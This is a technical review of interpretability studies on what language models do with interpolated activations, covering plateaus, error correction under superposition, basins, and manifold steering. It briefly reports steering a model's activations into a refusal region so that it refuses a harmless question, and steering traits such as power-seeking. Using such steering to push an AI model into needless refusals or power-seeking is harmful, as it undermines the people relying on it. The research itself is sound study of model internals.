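Janiak and colleagues illustrate the change with two-dimensional slices through activation space. Each slice passes through three real activations, and they colour every point by how close the model's output is to the output at each of the three. The one-dimensional curves, by contrast, measure distance from only one end. Before training, the colours blend smoothly. After 50 billion or more tokens, the slices show patches of nearly uniform colour, whose borders sharpen up to the last checkpoint, at 2,750 billion tokens. In some slices, a region appears to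 split in two during training. The median curve could therefore sharpen because existing boundaries become steeper or new ones appear between passages that used to share a region.

Larger models have sharper curves in both families. But OLMo-7B also has 32 layers to OLMo-1B's 16, so the mixture passes through about twice as many layers before the measurement. Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B both have 28 layers, which makes them a better test of size alone.

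When Janiak and colleagues interpolated after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump near the middle. This result is preliminary and comes from one model, but it suggests that a response can look like a switch after layer 1 and more gradual later in the same model, so an experiment at a single layer can't support a general claim about how a network treats mixtures.

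They report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, "with a notable exception of Gemma", but give no further details.

### One boundary and thousands of gates

In a network with ReLU units, activation space divides into polytopes, regions within which no unit switches on or off. The network is exactly linear inside each one. Janiak and colleagues argue that stable regions are far larger than these polytopes.

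Their evidence comes from the MLPs of Qwen2-0.5B, in which each hidden unit has a gate that controls how much it passes on. The gates are smooth, so a change of sign only roughly corresponds to a ReLU switching on or off. For each pair of prompts, hundreds or thousands of the last layer's 4,864 gates had different signs at α = 0 and α = 1, although the output usually crossed only one boundary between those points.

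They call this a weak lower bound on the number of polytope boundaries the line crosses, because it leaves out the other 23 layers and any gate that flips and then flips back. But it doesn't establish that a stable region contains many polytopes, since comparing the two ends doesn't show where on the line the gates flipped. If nearly all of them flipped at the jump, the flat stretches might contain very few polytope boundaries. Counting flips between neighbouring values of α would show where they occurred.

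### A blend of two words

The conversion from logits to probabilities can't explain the jumps in d(α), because Janiak and colleagues measure the distance before the model computes any logits. For the three dissimilar pairs, they also plotted the logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions, such as "a" and "quiet". Scaled to run from 0 to 1, this difference jumps much as d(α) does. The layers after the intervention must therefore cause at least part of the jump. However, the scaled plot doesn't show how large the change in logits is, and because it covers only two words per pair, it doesn't show whether a third word becomes the most likely one partway along the line.

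It is harder to say what the model is blending. Changing "very" to "in" changes the part of speech, the sentence's grammar and almost everything that could come next. The pair "call her" and "call him" comes closest to varying a single concept, but "her" can also mean "belonging to her", so the model predicts "mom" after "her" and a full stop after "him". A sharp jump between these predictions could come from grammar rather than gender.

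The result also depends on where the output is measured. Suppose someone mixes the activations at the last word of "The apple on the table is red" and "The apple on the table is green". The next word is probably similar in both cases, perhaps a full stop or "and", so d(α) could be small and rise almost linearly. If a question about the apple's colour follows, the answer might still flip abruptly as α increases. Janiak and colleagues measure the output only at the position where they insert the mixture, so their curves don't show how the blended colour would affect the model's output later in the text.

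*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) interpolates between word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. It reports that these mixtures have meaning for language models even when they correspond to no well-defined concept. This is compatible with plateaus, because a mixture near the middle of the line could have its own meaning while mixtures near either end have almost the same effect as the word at that end.

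### Barriers in newer models

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) looked for similar jumps in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved along a circle around the origin instead of a straight line, so the mixture never becomes shorter. At each angle they measured the output's speed, which is how far it moves for a small further rotation. A plateau appears as a stretch of low speed and a jump as a peak.

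Along the line between two activations from real texts, the model's output changed slowly in two stretches, with a peak in speed between them. Pairs of artificial activations generally had no such peak. Some of these activations came from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, and others were made by shuffling each coordinate among the real activations. A randomly chosen real pair had a higher peak than a randomly chosen artificial pair 94% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of artificial activation.

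The control makes a linear explanation implausible. The average squared length of a linear map's outputs depends only on the map and the mean and covariance of its inputs, so layers that acted linearly should treat real and Gaussian activations much alike. The result is narrower than Janiak's in some respects. In Llama, for example, the peaks appear in the output of layers 16 to 19, not in the final prediction. Finlayson and colleagues also removed the preceding text in many of their experiments, leaving only a start-of-sequence marker.

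They also ran sweeps along a single concept. They averaged Llama's activations over English Wikipedia pages and over Chinese ones, and used the difference as the direction for language. As an English activation rotates in this direction, the speed starts low, rises to a peak and then falls again. The model's most likely next token is English in the first low-speed stretch and Chinese in the second.

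The top token would switch abruptly even in a linear network, so the speed is more informative here. The switch can also come before or after the halfway point. In a map that also includes Greek, the English region is much larger than the other two, so an English activation may have to move more than halfway before the language changes.

Finlayson and colleagues tested whether these regions matter for the model's behaviour by using them to set the steering strength. Adding the full English-to-Chinese difference made the top token Chinese for 59% of 10,000 Wikipedia tokens and left it in another language for 17%. For the rest, the top token was punctuation or something else with no particular language. In a second test, on general web text, they compared several ways to choose the strength.

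| Strength of steering, web text | Top token Chinese | Top token in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Full average difference | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Best fixed strength | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Slowest point of the next region | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Aiming each activation at the slowest point of the neighbouring region worked better than any tuned fixed strength, though only modestly better than a well-chosen one. This is evidence that the regions help determine the output. Language is also an extreme case, because changing it changes nearly every possible next word. In that respect, two languages are more like "very" and "in" than "red" and "green".

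They found a similar structure in Llama 3 8B Instruct along a direction for refusing requests. At many positions in a response, there was one region for complying and another, often shallower, for refusing. Moving the activation at only the first position of the response into the refusal region made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

### Two concepts at once

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, start from an unrelated piece of text and add two concepts in varying amounts, like adding some red and some green to a colourless apple. They get a direction for gender by averaging the differences between at least 30 matched pairs of sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and do the same for wealth, verb tense, languages and other concepts. They then rotate an early activation towards one direction or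 a mixture of two, and measure how far the residual stream has moved near the end of the model.

They find plateaus here too, including in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception Janiak and colleagues mention doesn't apply to every Gemma model and every method. It may depend on the Gemma version, or on whether the activation is rotated towards a concept or moved in a straight line towards another activation.

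For each pair of concepts, they record how far each direction must go by itself to push the output past a fixed threshold, and then how far various mixtures must go. Let x and y be the amounts of the two concepts in a mixture, each as a share of what that concept needs alone. The mixtures that just reach the threshold fit the curve

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1.

If p = 2, the curve is a circle, and an even mixture needs a change of the same total size as either concept alone. For general p, the change must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large. For wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, p was 2.40, so the even mixture needed a change about 6% larger. Over 318 pairs of concepts, the median p was 2.30, or about 5% larger. For random directions it was 2.02, or less than 1% larger. The pattern held in all six models tested, and p fell towards 2 as the directions were rotated away from the concepts.

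The effect is consistent but small, and a linear network could produce it for any one pair. If two concepts push the output in partly opposite directions, some of their effects cancel, so a mixture has to go further to have the same effect. A cosine of −0.11 between the two effects would be enough to produce the 6% difference. But cancellation could explain the whole pattern only if it were common among concepts and rare among random directions.

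When the steering is strong enough, the two concepts can appear together. Given the words "The other day I met someone who", Gemma-2-9B wrote about a man too poor to buy food when steered towards poverty, and about a woman's earrings when steered towards female. When steered towards both, it described a homeless woman. Wealth and gender are separate attributes, so one person can have any combination of them, whereas red and green are alternative values of a single attribute, the apple's colour.

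A mixture with half the amount that each concept needs alone gives a sum of 0.5ᵖ + 0.5ᵖ, which is 0.5 for p = 2 and 0.38 for p = 2.4, well below the threshold of 1. If red and green followed the same rule, adding half of each to a colourless apple could leave the model on the colourless plateau, with an output close to the one it gives when the text mentions no colour.

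## Why outputs stay flat and then jump

One explanation for the plateaus is that the layers of a language model correct small errors. A model probably stores far more features (concepts or other properties of the text) than its activations have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Each active feature then interferes slightly with the others. If later layers remove this interference, they should also remove a small amount of a second activation that an experimenter mixes in.

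### Rounding away interference

Twenty-one directions of length 1 can fit into 20 dimensions so that every pair has a dot product of −0.05. Suppose each direction encodes a feature that is either on or off, and the activation is the sum of the directions for the features that are on. The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. If "apple" and "red" are on, the reading for each is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The other 19 features are off, but their readings are −0.1 instead of 0 because each active feature contributes −0.05 of interference.

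Errors of this size do little harm in a single layer. But as Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, point out, they can grow exponentially when every layer computes from the slightly wrong results of the layer before. If each layer doubled an error of 0.02, it would reach 0.64 after five layers, and the network could no longer tell whether the feature was on. Hänni and colleagues therefore place an error-correction layer after every computing layer. It is built from this function:

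round(x) = 3 [ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)].

The result is 0 when x is below 1/3 and 1 when x is above 2/3, and it rises in a straight line in between. This turns the reading of 0.95 into 1 and the readings of −0.1 into 0, which removes the interference.

In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, features share neurons, because giving each feature its own rounding unit would take more units than the network has dimensions. Each feature connects to a random set of neurons, with a random sign for each connection. When the feature is on, it adds 1 or −1 to each of those neurons, depending on the sign. Every neuron then rounds its total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using a staircase made from copies of the function above. The next layer reads a feature by averaging over its neurons after undoing the signs. This can go wrong if interference shifts a neuron's total by more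 than 1/3, or if three active features push the same neuron in the same direction. Both are rare when only a few features are on at a time. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network with 10,000 neurons per layer could carry about a million features through many layers this way.

Adler and Shavit reach a similar conclusion about depth in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024). They write that an earlier method was limited to a single layer because errors accumulated, and that their own construction works at any depth because it removes the error. These proofs show what a network could do with suitable weights. They give a reason to look for error correction in trained models, but don't show that training produces it.

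### What rounding does to a mixture

Suppose an experimenter mixes the activations for a red apple and a green apple. Ignoring interference, the green feature has strength α and the red feature has strength 1 − α. A correction layer removes green as noise when α is below 1/3 and raises it to full strength when α is above 2/3. It does the reverse to red. Each later correction layer applies the same function to the previous one's output.

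| α | Green after one layer | After two layers | After three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After two layers, all of the change takes place between α = 0.44 and α = 0.56, so the output is almost exactly the threshold function g from earlier. Each further layer makes the jump three times as steep. If this account is right, the plateaus should become flatter and the jump sharper as more layers process the mixture.

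Correcting each feature separately doesn't guarantee a clean switch from red to green. Near the midpoint, the output may have neither colour or both, unless the network also has some way for each colour to suppress the other. With the interference from the 21-feature example included, red and green each read 0.425 at α = 0.5. The first correction layer reduces both to 0.275, and the second removes them, which leaves an apple with no colour. If the overlaps between these features had been +0.05 instead of −0.05, both readings would have been 0.575, and two layers would have brought both colours to full strength.

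Hänni and colleagues assume that features are either on or off and that few are on at once. Rounding to on or off would destroy the information in a feature that comes in degrees, such as a height or a sum, so a network that needs that information can't round the feature this way. They call the plateaus in GPT-2 only "weak evidence" for error correction, and say their whole way of looking at the computation might be confused.

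### Artificial combinations of features

If layers correct each feature separately, any sparse combination of features should sit on a plateau, even one that no text has ever produced. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They used a sparse autoencoder to break real activations into a few learned directions, called latents, then built artificial activations by swapping in other latents at the same strengths. In a simple version, each replacement was active about as rarely as the latent it replaced. A structured version also matched the angle between each latent and the strongest latent in the activation.

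In one experiment, Giglemiani and colleagues started from a real activation, moved towards a target in steps of length 0.5, and recorded where the final layer's activation changed fastest. This jump came after 41.1 steps on average when the target was another real activation, and after 52.5 when it was a random vector with the same mean and covariance. Real targets were about 40 units away, so the jump came roughly halfway. They also tried two kinds of artificial target. The jump came after 43.5 steps for structured targets, close to the figure for real ones, and after 49.6 for simple targets. Part of the gap between these two arose because the simple targets were further away, and it shrank when they scaled the steps to the distance.

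The second experiment tests error correction more directly. It moved artificial activations towards random ones, did the same with real ones, and measured how far each could go before the final layer's activation had moved by 20 units. Real activations could go furthest, followed by the structured artificial ones and then the simple ones. The autoencoder's inaccuracy explained little of the difference between the real and structured activations.

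This counts against the idea that layers clean up each feature independently. The idea could still hold if latents aren't the model's true features, because the artificial activations would then have contained errors from the start. Alternatively, the layers may protect whole combinations of features that occur in real text. In that case, the theory of Hänni and colleagues would be wrong about what the layers protect, and the model's reading of a mixture of red and green would depend on the rest of the sentence as well as on the proportions of the two colors.

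### Which layers make the plateaus

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, looked for the source of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token, and mixed the activations at that token. They rotated the direction evenly from one activation to the other while changing the length evenly as well, so the mixture never became unusually short. If x is the resulting state later in the model, and A and B are the corresponding states for the two prompts, they plotted

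‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖).

This measure is 0 at the first prompt and 1 at the second, and it rises in a straight line if x moves steadily from A to B. A flat start is therefore informative, unlike in a plot of KL divergence.

The plateaus appeared gradually, with each layer flattening them a little more and steepening the boundary between them. Inserting the mixture later in the model gave a gentler curve, and the number of layers between the insertion and the measurement mattered most. With that number held fixed, early layers sharpened the curve more than late ones. Repeated rounding predicts this pattern, although the real layers steepen the jump by far less than the factor of three per layer in the table.

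To find out which part of each layer caused the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim replaced the output of every attention block with its average over the whole sweep, so that it no longer varied with α. The curves hardly changed. When they did the same to the MLPs, the plateaus disappeared.

This result agrees with the theory, which puts the correction in MLP layers. It shows that the bend arises there, but it's weaker evidence that the bend exists to remove errors. MLPs supply most of the nonlinearity that acts within a single position, so fixing their outputs would straighten the curve whatever the MLPs had been doing.

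They also measured how strongly each MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. This sensitivity was low on the plateaus and rose sharply at the boundary. The gate counts of Janiak and colleagues left open whether hidden units switch on or off more densely at the jump. In GPT-2 Large they do, even after dividing by how far the MLP's input has moved, so the flat stretches contain fewer switches. The plots are for individual pairs of prompts, and a comparison pair without plateaus did not show this clustering of switches.

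### Whether concepts get special treatment

General robustness to noise would also produce plateaus. The theory predicts, more specifically, that layers respond more to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change spread over several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed their exponent p to measure this. At p = 2, a change that mixes two directions leaves the plateau at the same size as a change along either direction alone, and above 2 the mixed change has to be larger.

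If p is 2, the response can't be especially sensitive to every feature in superposition. It is then a quadratic function of the change, which has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the activation has dimensions. With more features than dimensions, some mixtures would always cause as strong a response as some features. If every feature had its own threshold and nothing else mattered, p would be infinite, and an even mixture of two features would have to be 41% larger than a change along one feature to cause the same response.

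| Kind of direction | Median p |
|---|---|
| Differences between matched sentences | 2.30 |
| Latents of a sparse autoencoder | 2.19 |
| Directions found by searching for large effects | 2.16 |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.02 |
| Random directions | 2.02 |
| Directions in which activations vary most | 1.97 |

For the most useful control, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim averaged 30 differences between randomly paired texts instead of matched sentences. The resulting directions reflect how real activations vary but have no concept in common, and the network responds to them in no special way. So the effect depends on the concept, not just on the direction being typical of real activations.

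But a median of 2.30 means that an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger, far less than 41%. They attribute the low value to the directions being imperfect estimates of the model's features. They support this with a small network built to remove noise from its input, in which the true features are known. There, p was between 3 and 3.4, which means an even mixture has to be about 12% to 15% larger. When they tilted the directions until their cosine similarity to the true features was about 0.8, p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6. The values in language models could therefore come from strong correction along roughly located features or from weak correction along well-located ones, and the experiment doesn't show which.

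A high p also isn't enough to identify a feature. In preliminary work, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

### Classifiers stretch the space between classes

Error correction would compress the space around real activations and stretch the space between them. Researchers have found similar stretching in image classifiers. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues study how much a network's hidden layers magnify a small patch of its input space in *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?* (2026). In very wide networks with random weights, the magnification depends only on the input's length. An earlier version, *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (2023), reports that training expands the areas along the boundaries between classes,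 both in small networks with two-number inputs and in deeper ones that classify handwritten digits or photographs.

Finlayson and colleagues cite these results among the evidence that language models expand the regions between tokens. The networks in the study classify images, so they support that claim only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because choosing the next token is also a kind of classification, but it points to a cause other than correcting interference. A network with two-number inputs and a simple task has little need to pack many features into few dimensions, so it should have little interference to correct. If its hidden layers still stretch the boundaries, learning to separate classes can be enough to cause the stretching.

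### Barriers along a circle

The most detailed evidence on language models comes from the circular sweeps of Finlayson and colleagues. For an activation x and a perpendicular direction u of length 1, the path is

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (u sin θ + x̂ cos θ),

where x̂ is x divided by its length. If f stands for the layers, the output's speed is the length of the derivative of f(γ(θ)) with respect to θ. It is low where the layers push neighbouring states together and high where they pull them apart. They call a stretch of low speed a basin, and a peak between two basins a barrier.

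They had tried straight lines first and found them hard to use. In models that normalise the update each layer adds to the residual stream, the update doesn't keep growing as the activation gets longer. Far out along a line, the layers add nearly the same vector c at every point, so the output approaches x + c. This problem affects lines that extend far past the two activations, so it isn't a reason to distrust a sweep from α = 0 to α = 1.

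Results from interpolating along circles and along lines need to be converted before they can be compared. For example, a base activation might have length 10 and a source activation perpendicular to it might have length 20.

| Path | Angle turned at halfway | Length at halfway | End of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 63° | 11.2 | Source activation |
| Even rotation, length changing evenly | 45° | 15 | Source activation |
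| Circle of fixed length | 45° | 10 | Source's direction, base's length |

The circle that starts at the base never reaches the source activation unless the two activations have the same length. A barrier at 45° on the circle has the same direction as α = 0.33 on the line, where the mixture is also shorter than on the circle. The measures also differ, because adding up the speed along a path gives the total distance the output has travelled, while the curves of Janiak and colleagues show its distance from its starting point. The total is larger if the output does not move in a straight line.

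In the earlier comparison, barriers separated pairs of natural activations, while pairs of artificial ones generally shared a basin. Finlayson and colleagues checked this on 128 new natural pairs, counting the barrier as zero when a pair shared a basin. The table gives each model's AUROC, the chance that a natural pair has a higher barrier than an artificial one. A score of 0.5 would mean that barrier height distinguishes the two kinds of pair no better than chance.

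| Artificial activations | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mean and covariance | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| Shuffled coordinates | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.986 |

Real and artificial activations both sit in regions of low speed, so the speed right at an activation doesn't distinguish them. The difference is that artificial activations lack a basin of their own. The speed curves for the two kinds didn't differ significantly in a single layer, so the barriers build up over several layers, as the plateaus do in GPT-2 Large.

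This is hard to explain by the statistics of the activations alone, but it doesn't establish that the layers correct a disturbed state by bringing it closer to a natural one. Finlayson and colleagues offer some evidence of such correction by tracking the length of activations. Natural activations become moderately longer from layer to layer, while artificial ones become shorter in many layers. An activation can shrink only if the vector a layer adds points partly against it, which is unlikely by chance because unrelated vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. As artificial activations pass through more layers, their growth approaches the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues take this to mean that the layers are moving the state into a more natural region. That is plausible, although two states can grow at the same rate without being alike in content.

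### Aiming for a basin

The English-to-Chinese steering test uses these basins to set the steering strength. For each activation, Finlayson and colleagues search along the Chinese direction, up to a maximum strength, for the slowest point of another basin and move the activation there. If the only other basin lies in the opposite direction, the model is often producing Chinese already, and they leave the activation unchanged. If they find no other basin, which happened less than 0.5% of the time, they use a fixed strength.

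The fixed strength used for comparison was tuned on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia. On 10,000 further Wikipedia tokens, the most likely next token was Chinese 69.1% of the time with the basin rule and 68.1% with the fixed strength. The gain was larger on the general web text reported earlier, at 77.9% against 74.8%. Both gains are statistically significant but modest. The rule closed about 9% of the gap between the fixed strength and the best possible strength for each token on Wikipedia, and about 41% on the web text.

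The gain is larger on unfamiliar text, perhaps because a strength tuned on one source may not suit another, while the rule measures each activation separately. The rule doesn't use the predicted word, so the speed of the output within layers 16 to 19 contains some information about where the model's answer will change language. But aiming away from a boundary would help in any system with boundaries between its answers, whether or not its layers correct errors.

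### Other causes of a flat curve

Normalisation distorts mixtures, as the shortened midpoint showed, and could exaggerate a jump. Shinkle and Heimersheim tested this with a version of GPT-2 Large whose layer normalisation other researchers had removed. Its curves were almost identical to the ordinary model's. However, it was first trained with normalisation and then trained further without it, so its MLPs may have learned to do what normalisation had done. Shinkle and Heimersheim also found that activations in the ordinary model become shorter near the boundary, which makes normalisation more sensitive there. Normalisation could therefore contribute to the jump in models that have it, but it can't produce the jump by itself, because Janiak and colleagues found nearly straight curves in untrained models with the same normalisation, and because the barriers appear on circles where the inserted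 activations all have the same length.

Attention can saturate, as in the failures of attribution patching. If mixing raises one attention score far above the others, its weight levels off near 1, and the head's output stops changing. In reply to a reader, the post *Activation plateaus* acknowledges that this could produce plateaus in principle. The frozen attention blocks show that saturation doesn't cause the plateaus in the GPT-2 Large examples. Finlayson and colleagues also found their barriers after removing almost all of the preceding text, which left few other tokens to attend to. Both results come from mixing and measuring at the same position. If someone mixes the colour of the apple and asks about it a sentence later, attention has to carry the colour forward, and saturation could matter a great deal.

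Training for confident predictions is much harder to rule out as an explanation. A model that learns to predict one next token confidently will have regions of steady output with steep boundaries between them, and this pattern should sharpen during training. Error correction predicts the same pattern. The absence of barriers between artificial activations doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because the model was never trained to make confident predictions from those activations. The finding that p exceeds 2 for concepts doesn't distinguish them either. Gender, wealth and language all affect which words come next, so a model could become sensitive to them just by learning to separate its predictions sharply.

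An experiment that varied the amount of superposition would help distinguish these explanations. One could train small networks on the same task, with equally confident answers, and give some of them enough dimensions to keep every feature perpendicular. The plateaus should weaken in those networks if they exist to remove interference, but remain if they come from confident predictions. The closest existing result is from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's noise-removing network, where p was highest when the number of features per neuron was highest. But that network was trained to remove noise, so it was bound to learn some form of correction.

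If jumps happen because the network corrects features separately, they should also appear inside the network for pairs that differ in meaning but not in the next word, because later layers still need a clean reading. The little evidence that exists is mildly unfavourable. Qwen2-0.5B moved between "mist" and "dust", which differ in meaning, almost in proportion to α. The two activations may have been too close together for a jump to show, or the model may separate only what it must to predict the next word.

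Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim raise another possible explanation, which also involves correction but doesn't assume separate features. Real activations may lie on a curved surface, and the layers may move any state that has left the surface back onto it. For an apple that is only ever red or green, this predicts much the same jump as rounding does, because the mixture can only return to red or green. The predictions differ when ordinary inputs also include intermediate colours. Rounding would still send the mixture to red or green, but a return to the surface could send it to yellow, and the output would then pass through the intermediate colours as α increased.

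## Halfway between ordered concepts such as weekdays and numbers

Ordered concepts give a clearer test than red and green because the order determines what lies in between. Tuesday is halfway between Monday and Wednesday, and 500 is halfway between 300 and 700. These values also appear in ordinary text, so a researcher can compare a mixture with the activation produced by text that mentions Tuesday. Ordered concepts also help distinguish the two kinds of error correction, since rounding should give Monday, Wednesday or no day at all, while a return to the surface of real activations could give Tuesday.

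The halfway point between two cyclic concepts depends on the direction you count. Halfway from Monday to Friday is Wednesday if you count forwards, but the shorter way round goes through the weekend.

### Seven days on a circle

A language model's average activations for the days of the week lie roughly in calendar order around a circle when plotted along the right two directions. If the circle has radius 1 and the days are evenly spaced, neighbouring days are 51.4° apart. As in the colour network, the midpoint of two points separated by an angle θ is cos(θ/2) from the centre.

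| Mixture at α = 0.5 | Angle between the days | Distance from the centre | Direction of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 51° | 0.90 | Between Monday and Tuesday |
| Monday and Wednesday | 103° | 0.62 | Tuesday |
| Monday and Thursday | 154° | 0.22 | Between Tuesday and Wednesday |

The midpoint of Monday and Wednesday lies on the line from the centre to Tuesday, but only 62% of the way along it. The midpoint of Monday and Thursday is so near the centre that it is only slightly closer to some days than to others. It is 0.81 from Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.97 from Monday and Thursday, and 1.22 from Saturday, the furthest day.

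The straight line from Monday to Thursday still passes the days in order. If the network answered with the nearest day, its answer would be Monday until α = 0.36, Tuesday until 0.5, Wednesday until 0.64 and then Thursday. Moving around the circle at a constant speed would give Tuesday and Wednesday a third of the path each, instead of a seventh. So the circle alone predicts that the days in between take up less of a straight path, but still appear.

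Skipping could happen if each day also has a direction of its own, perpendicular to the circle and to the other days' directions. A mixture of Monday and Thursday then contains half of what is specific to each of them and nothing that is specific to Tuesday or Wednesday. Suppose the network scores each day by the dot product of the mixture with that day's activation, and a share s of each activation's squared length lies in its own direction. At the midpoint, the scores are

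Monday and Thursday: 0.05(1 − s) + 0.5s

Tuesday and Wednesday: 0.20(1 − s).

If s is above about 0.23, Monday or Thursday has the top score at every point on the line, and Tuesday and Wednesday never do. The output can therefore jump from Monday to Thursday even in a network that reads the mixture linearly, without any plateaus.

### Straight and curved paths in Llama

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved paths through the activation space of Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts were addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They recorded the activation after layer 28 of 32, at the last token before the model answers. Then they averaged the activations of all prompts with the same answer, so "two days after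 Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards the Wednesday average.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through these averages, using the 64 directions in which the activations vary most. The curve is a closed loop for weekdays and months and an open line for letters and ages. Researchers call a curve or surface like this an activation manifold. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities for the possible answers, plus a single category for all other tokens. For weekdays this curve is also a loop, because a model that answers "Friday" gives most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday.

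Distances along the two curves have a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.999 for ages. Straight-line distances between activations correlate less strongly with distances along the output curve, at 0.89 for weekdays and 0.36 for ages.

In the main experiment, they moved the activation from one average to another through 50 points, along either a straight line or the fitted curve, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. On the curved paths, probability shifted steadily from each value to the next, but on the straight paths it jumped between values that aren't neighbours, which they call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated tokens was higher than that of any single day, month, letter or age.

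Wurgaft and colleagues measured how natural the outputs along the path were by adding up each output's distance to the nearest point on the output curve. A lower total means more natural outputs.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The straight paths score about 2.8 times as high on average. If the model is normally almost certain of one day, an output split evenly between Monday and Thursday is about 0.35 from the curve. A total of 0.93 over 50 points is therefore equivalent to fewer than three such outputs, which is consistent with a path that stays on one answer, jumps to another, and stays there. The score measures distance from the nearest ordinary output, so a quick jump between two ordinary answers adds little to it, and it understates how badly the straight paths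 get the order wrong.

### What the fitted curve guarantees

The order of the outputs is partly built into the method, because the curve passes exactly through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday. When a curved path from Monday to Thursday reaches Tuesday, the experiment inserts the average state of real prompts whose answer is Tuesday, at least in the 64 directions. This is close to an ordinary full swap, so the model should answer "Tuesday" however it handles mixtures.

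How much a path reveals about the states between concepts depends on the task. One of the published age paths runs from 36 to 91 and passes through the averages for the 54 ages in between, but the experiment samples only 50 points on each path. Every sampled state is therefore close to the average for some real age, so the result provides little evidence about what lies between ages. A path from Monday to Thursday passes through only two averages, and most of its sampled points lie in the gaps. The steady shift of probability across those gaps is evidence about the states between days, because a network could have kept answering "Monday" for the first half of the gap between Monday and Tuesday and then switched to "Tuesday".

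The straight and curved paths also differ in how much of the activation they change. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the whole activation on straight paths but only its 64 fitted components on curved paths, leaving the rest unchanged. This could explain some of the difference in naturalness. A straight path restricted to the same 64 components would be a better control.

### From outputs back to activations

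In the reverse experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues picked 20 points along the output curve, for example from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would make the model produce those outputs. They did not choose the activation path in advance. The search started from a straight line and adjusted ten control points in the 32 directions of greatest variation, so any bend in the path came from the search.

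They then measured how closely the resulting path and a straight line each followed the curve they had fitted to the activations. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Task | Straight line (R²) | Path found from outputs (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 0.24 | 0.47 |

This is better evidence than the ordered outputs. Many activations can give the same seven probabilities, so the search could have found a path that looked nothing like the fitted curve. The path also had to produce the outputs between days, as well as those at each day.

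Two details weaken the result. The R² counts only the directions in which the fitted curve extends, so the path could stray in other directions without lowering it. For months, letters and ages, the search also penalised activations whose length did not change steadily from one end of the path to the other. Activations along a straight line across a circle are shorter in the middle, so this penalty alone could push the path outwards into an arc. The weekday search had no such penalty and still reached an R² of 0.77.

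### Curved paths that do not use the averages

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, offer a further check, because their curved paths don't have to pass through any averages. They trained a small network to map activations into a space where distance reflects how much the model's outputs differ. Their path between two activations is the shortest one by this distance. The method needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven day names, but it isn't given the answer to each prompt or the fact that the days form a cycle.

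On the same four tasks in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, these paths gave more natural outputs than the baselines by a factor of 12 for weekdays and 2.4 for months. The baselines included straight lines and the curve through the averages. But the new paths did worse for letters and ages, and the weekday result comes from only 49 distinct questions, each phrased in 21 ways.

Oozeer and colleagues warn that their comparison is also uneven, but in the opposite direction from Wurgaft's. Their new curved paths replace the whole activation, while the baselines change only 64 components. If replacing the whole activation makes outputs less natural, that could explain why Wurgaft's straight paths scored poorly, but it would have put Oozeer's curved paths at a disadvantage. If it makes outputs more natural, that could explain why Oozeer's curved paths scored well, but it would have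 helped Wurgaft's straight paths. So this difference can't easily explain why curved paths did better in both studies on weekdays and months.

Curvature may also matter for concepts without an obvious order. In *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026), the advantage of curved over straight steering grew with curvature on artificial data spread over patches of a sphere. At high curvature, curved steering strayed about a third as far from the data as straight steering did. The paper also reports that curved steering worked better for traits such as power-seeking in two small language models.

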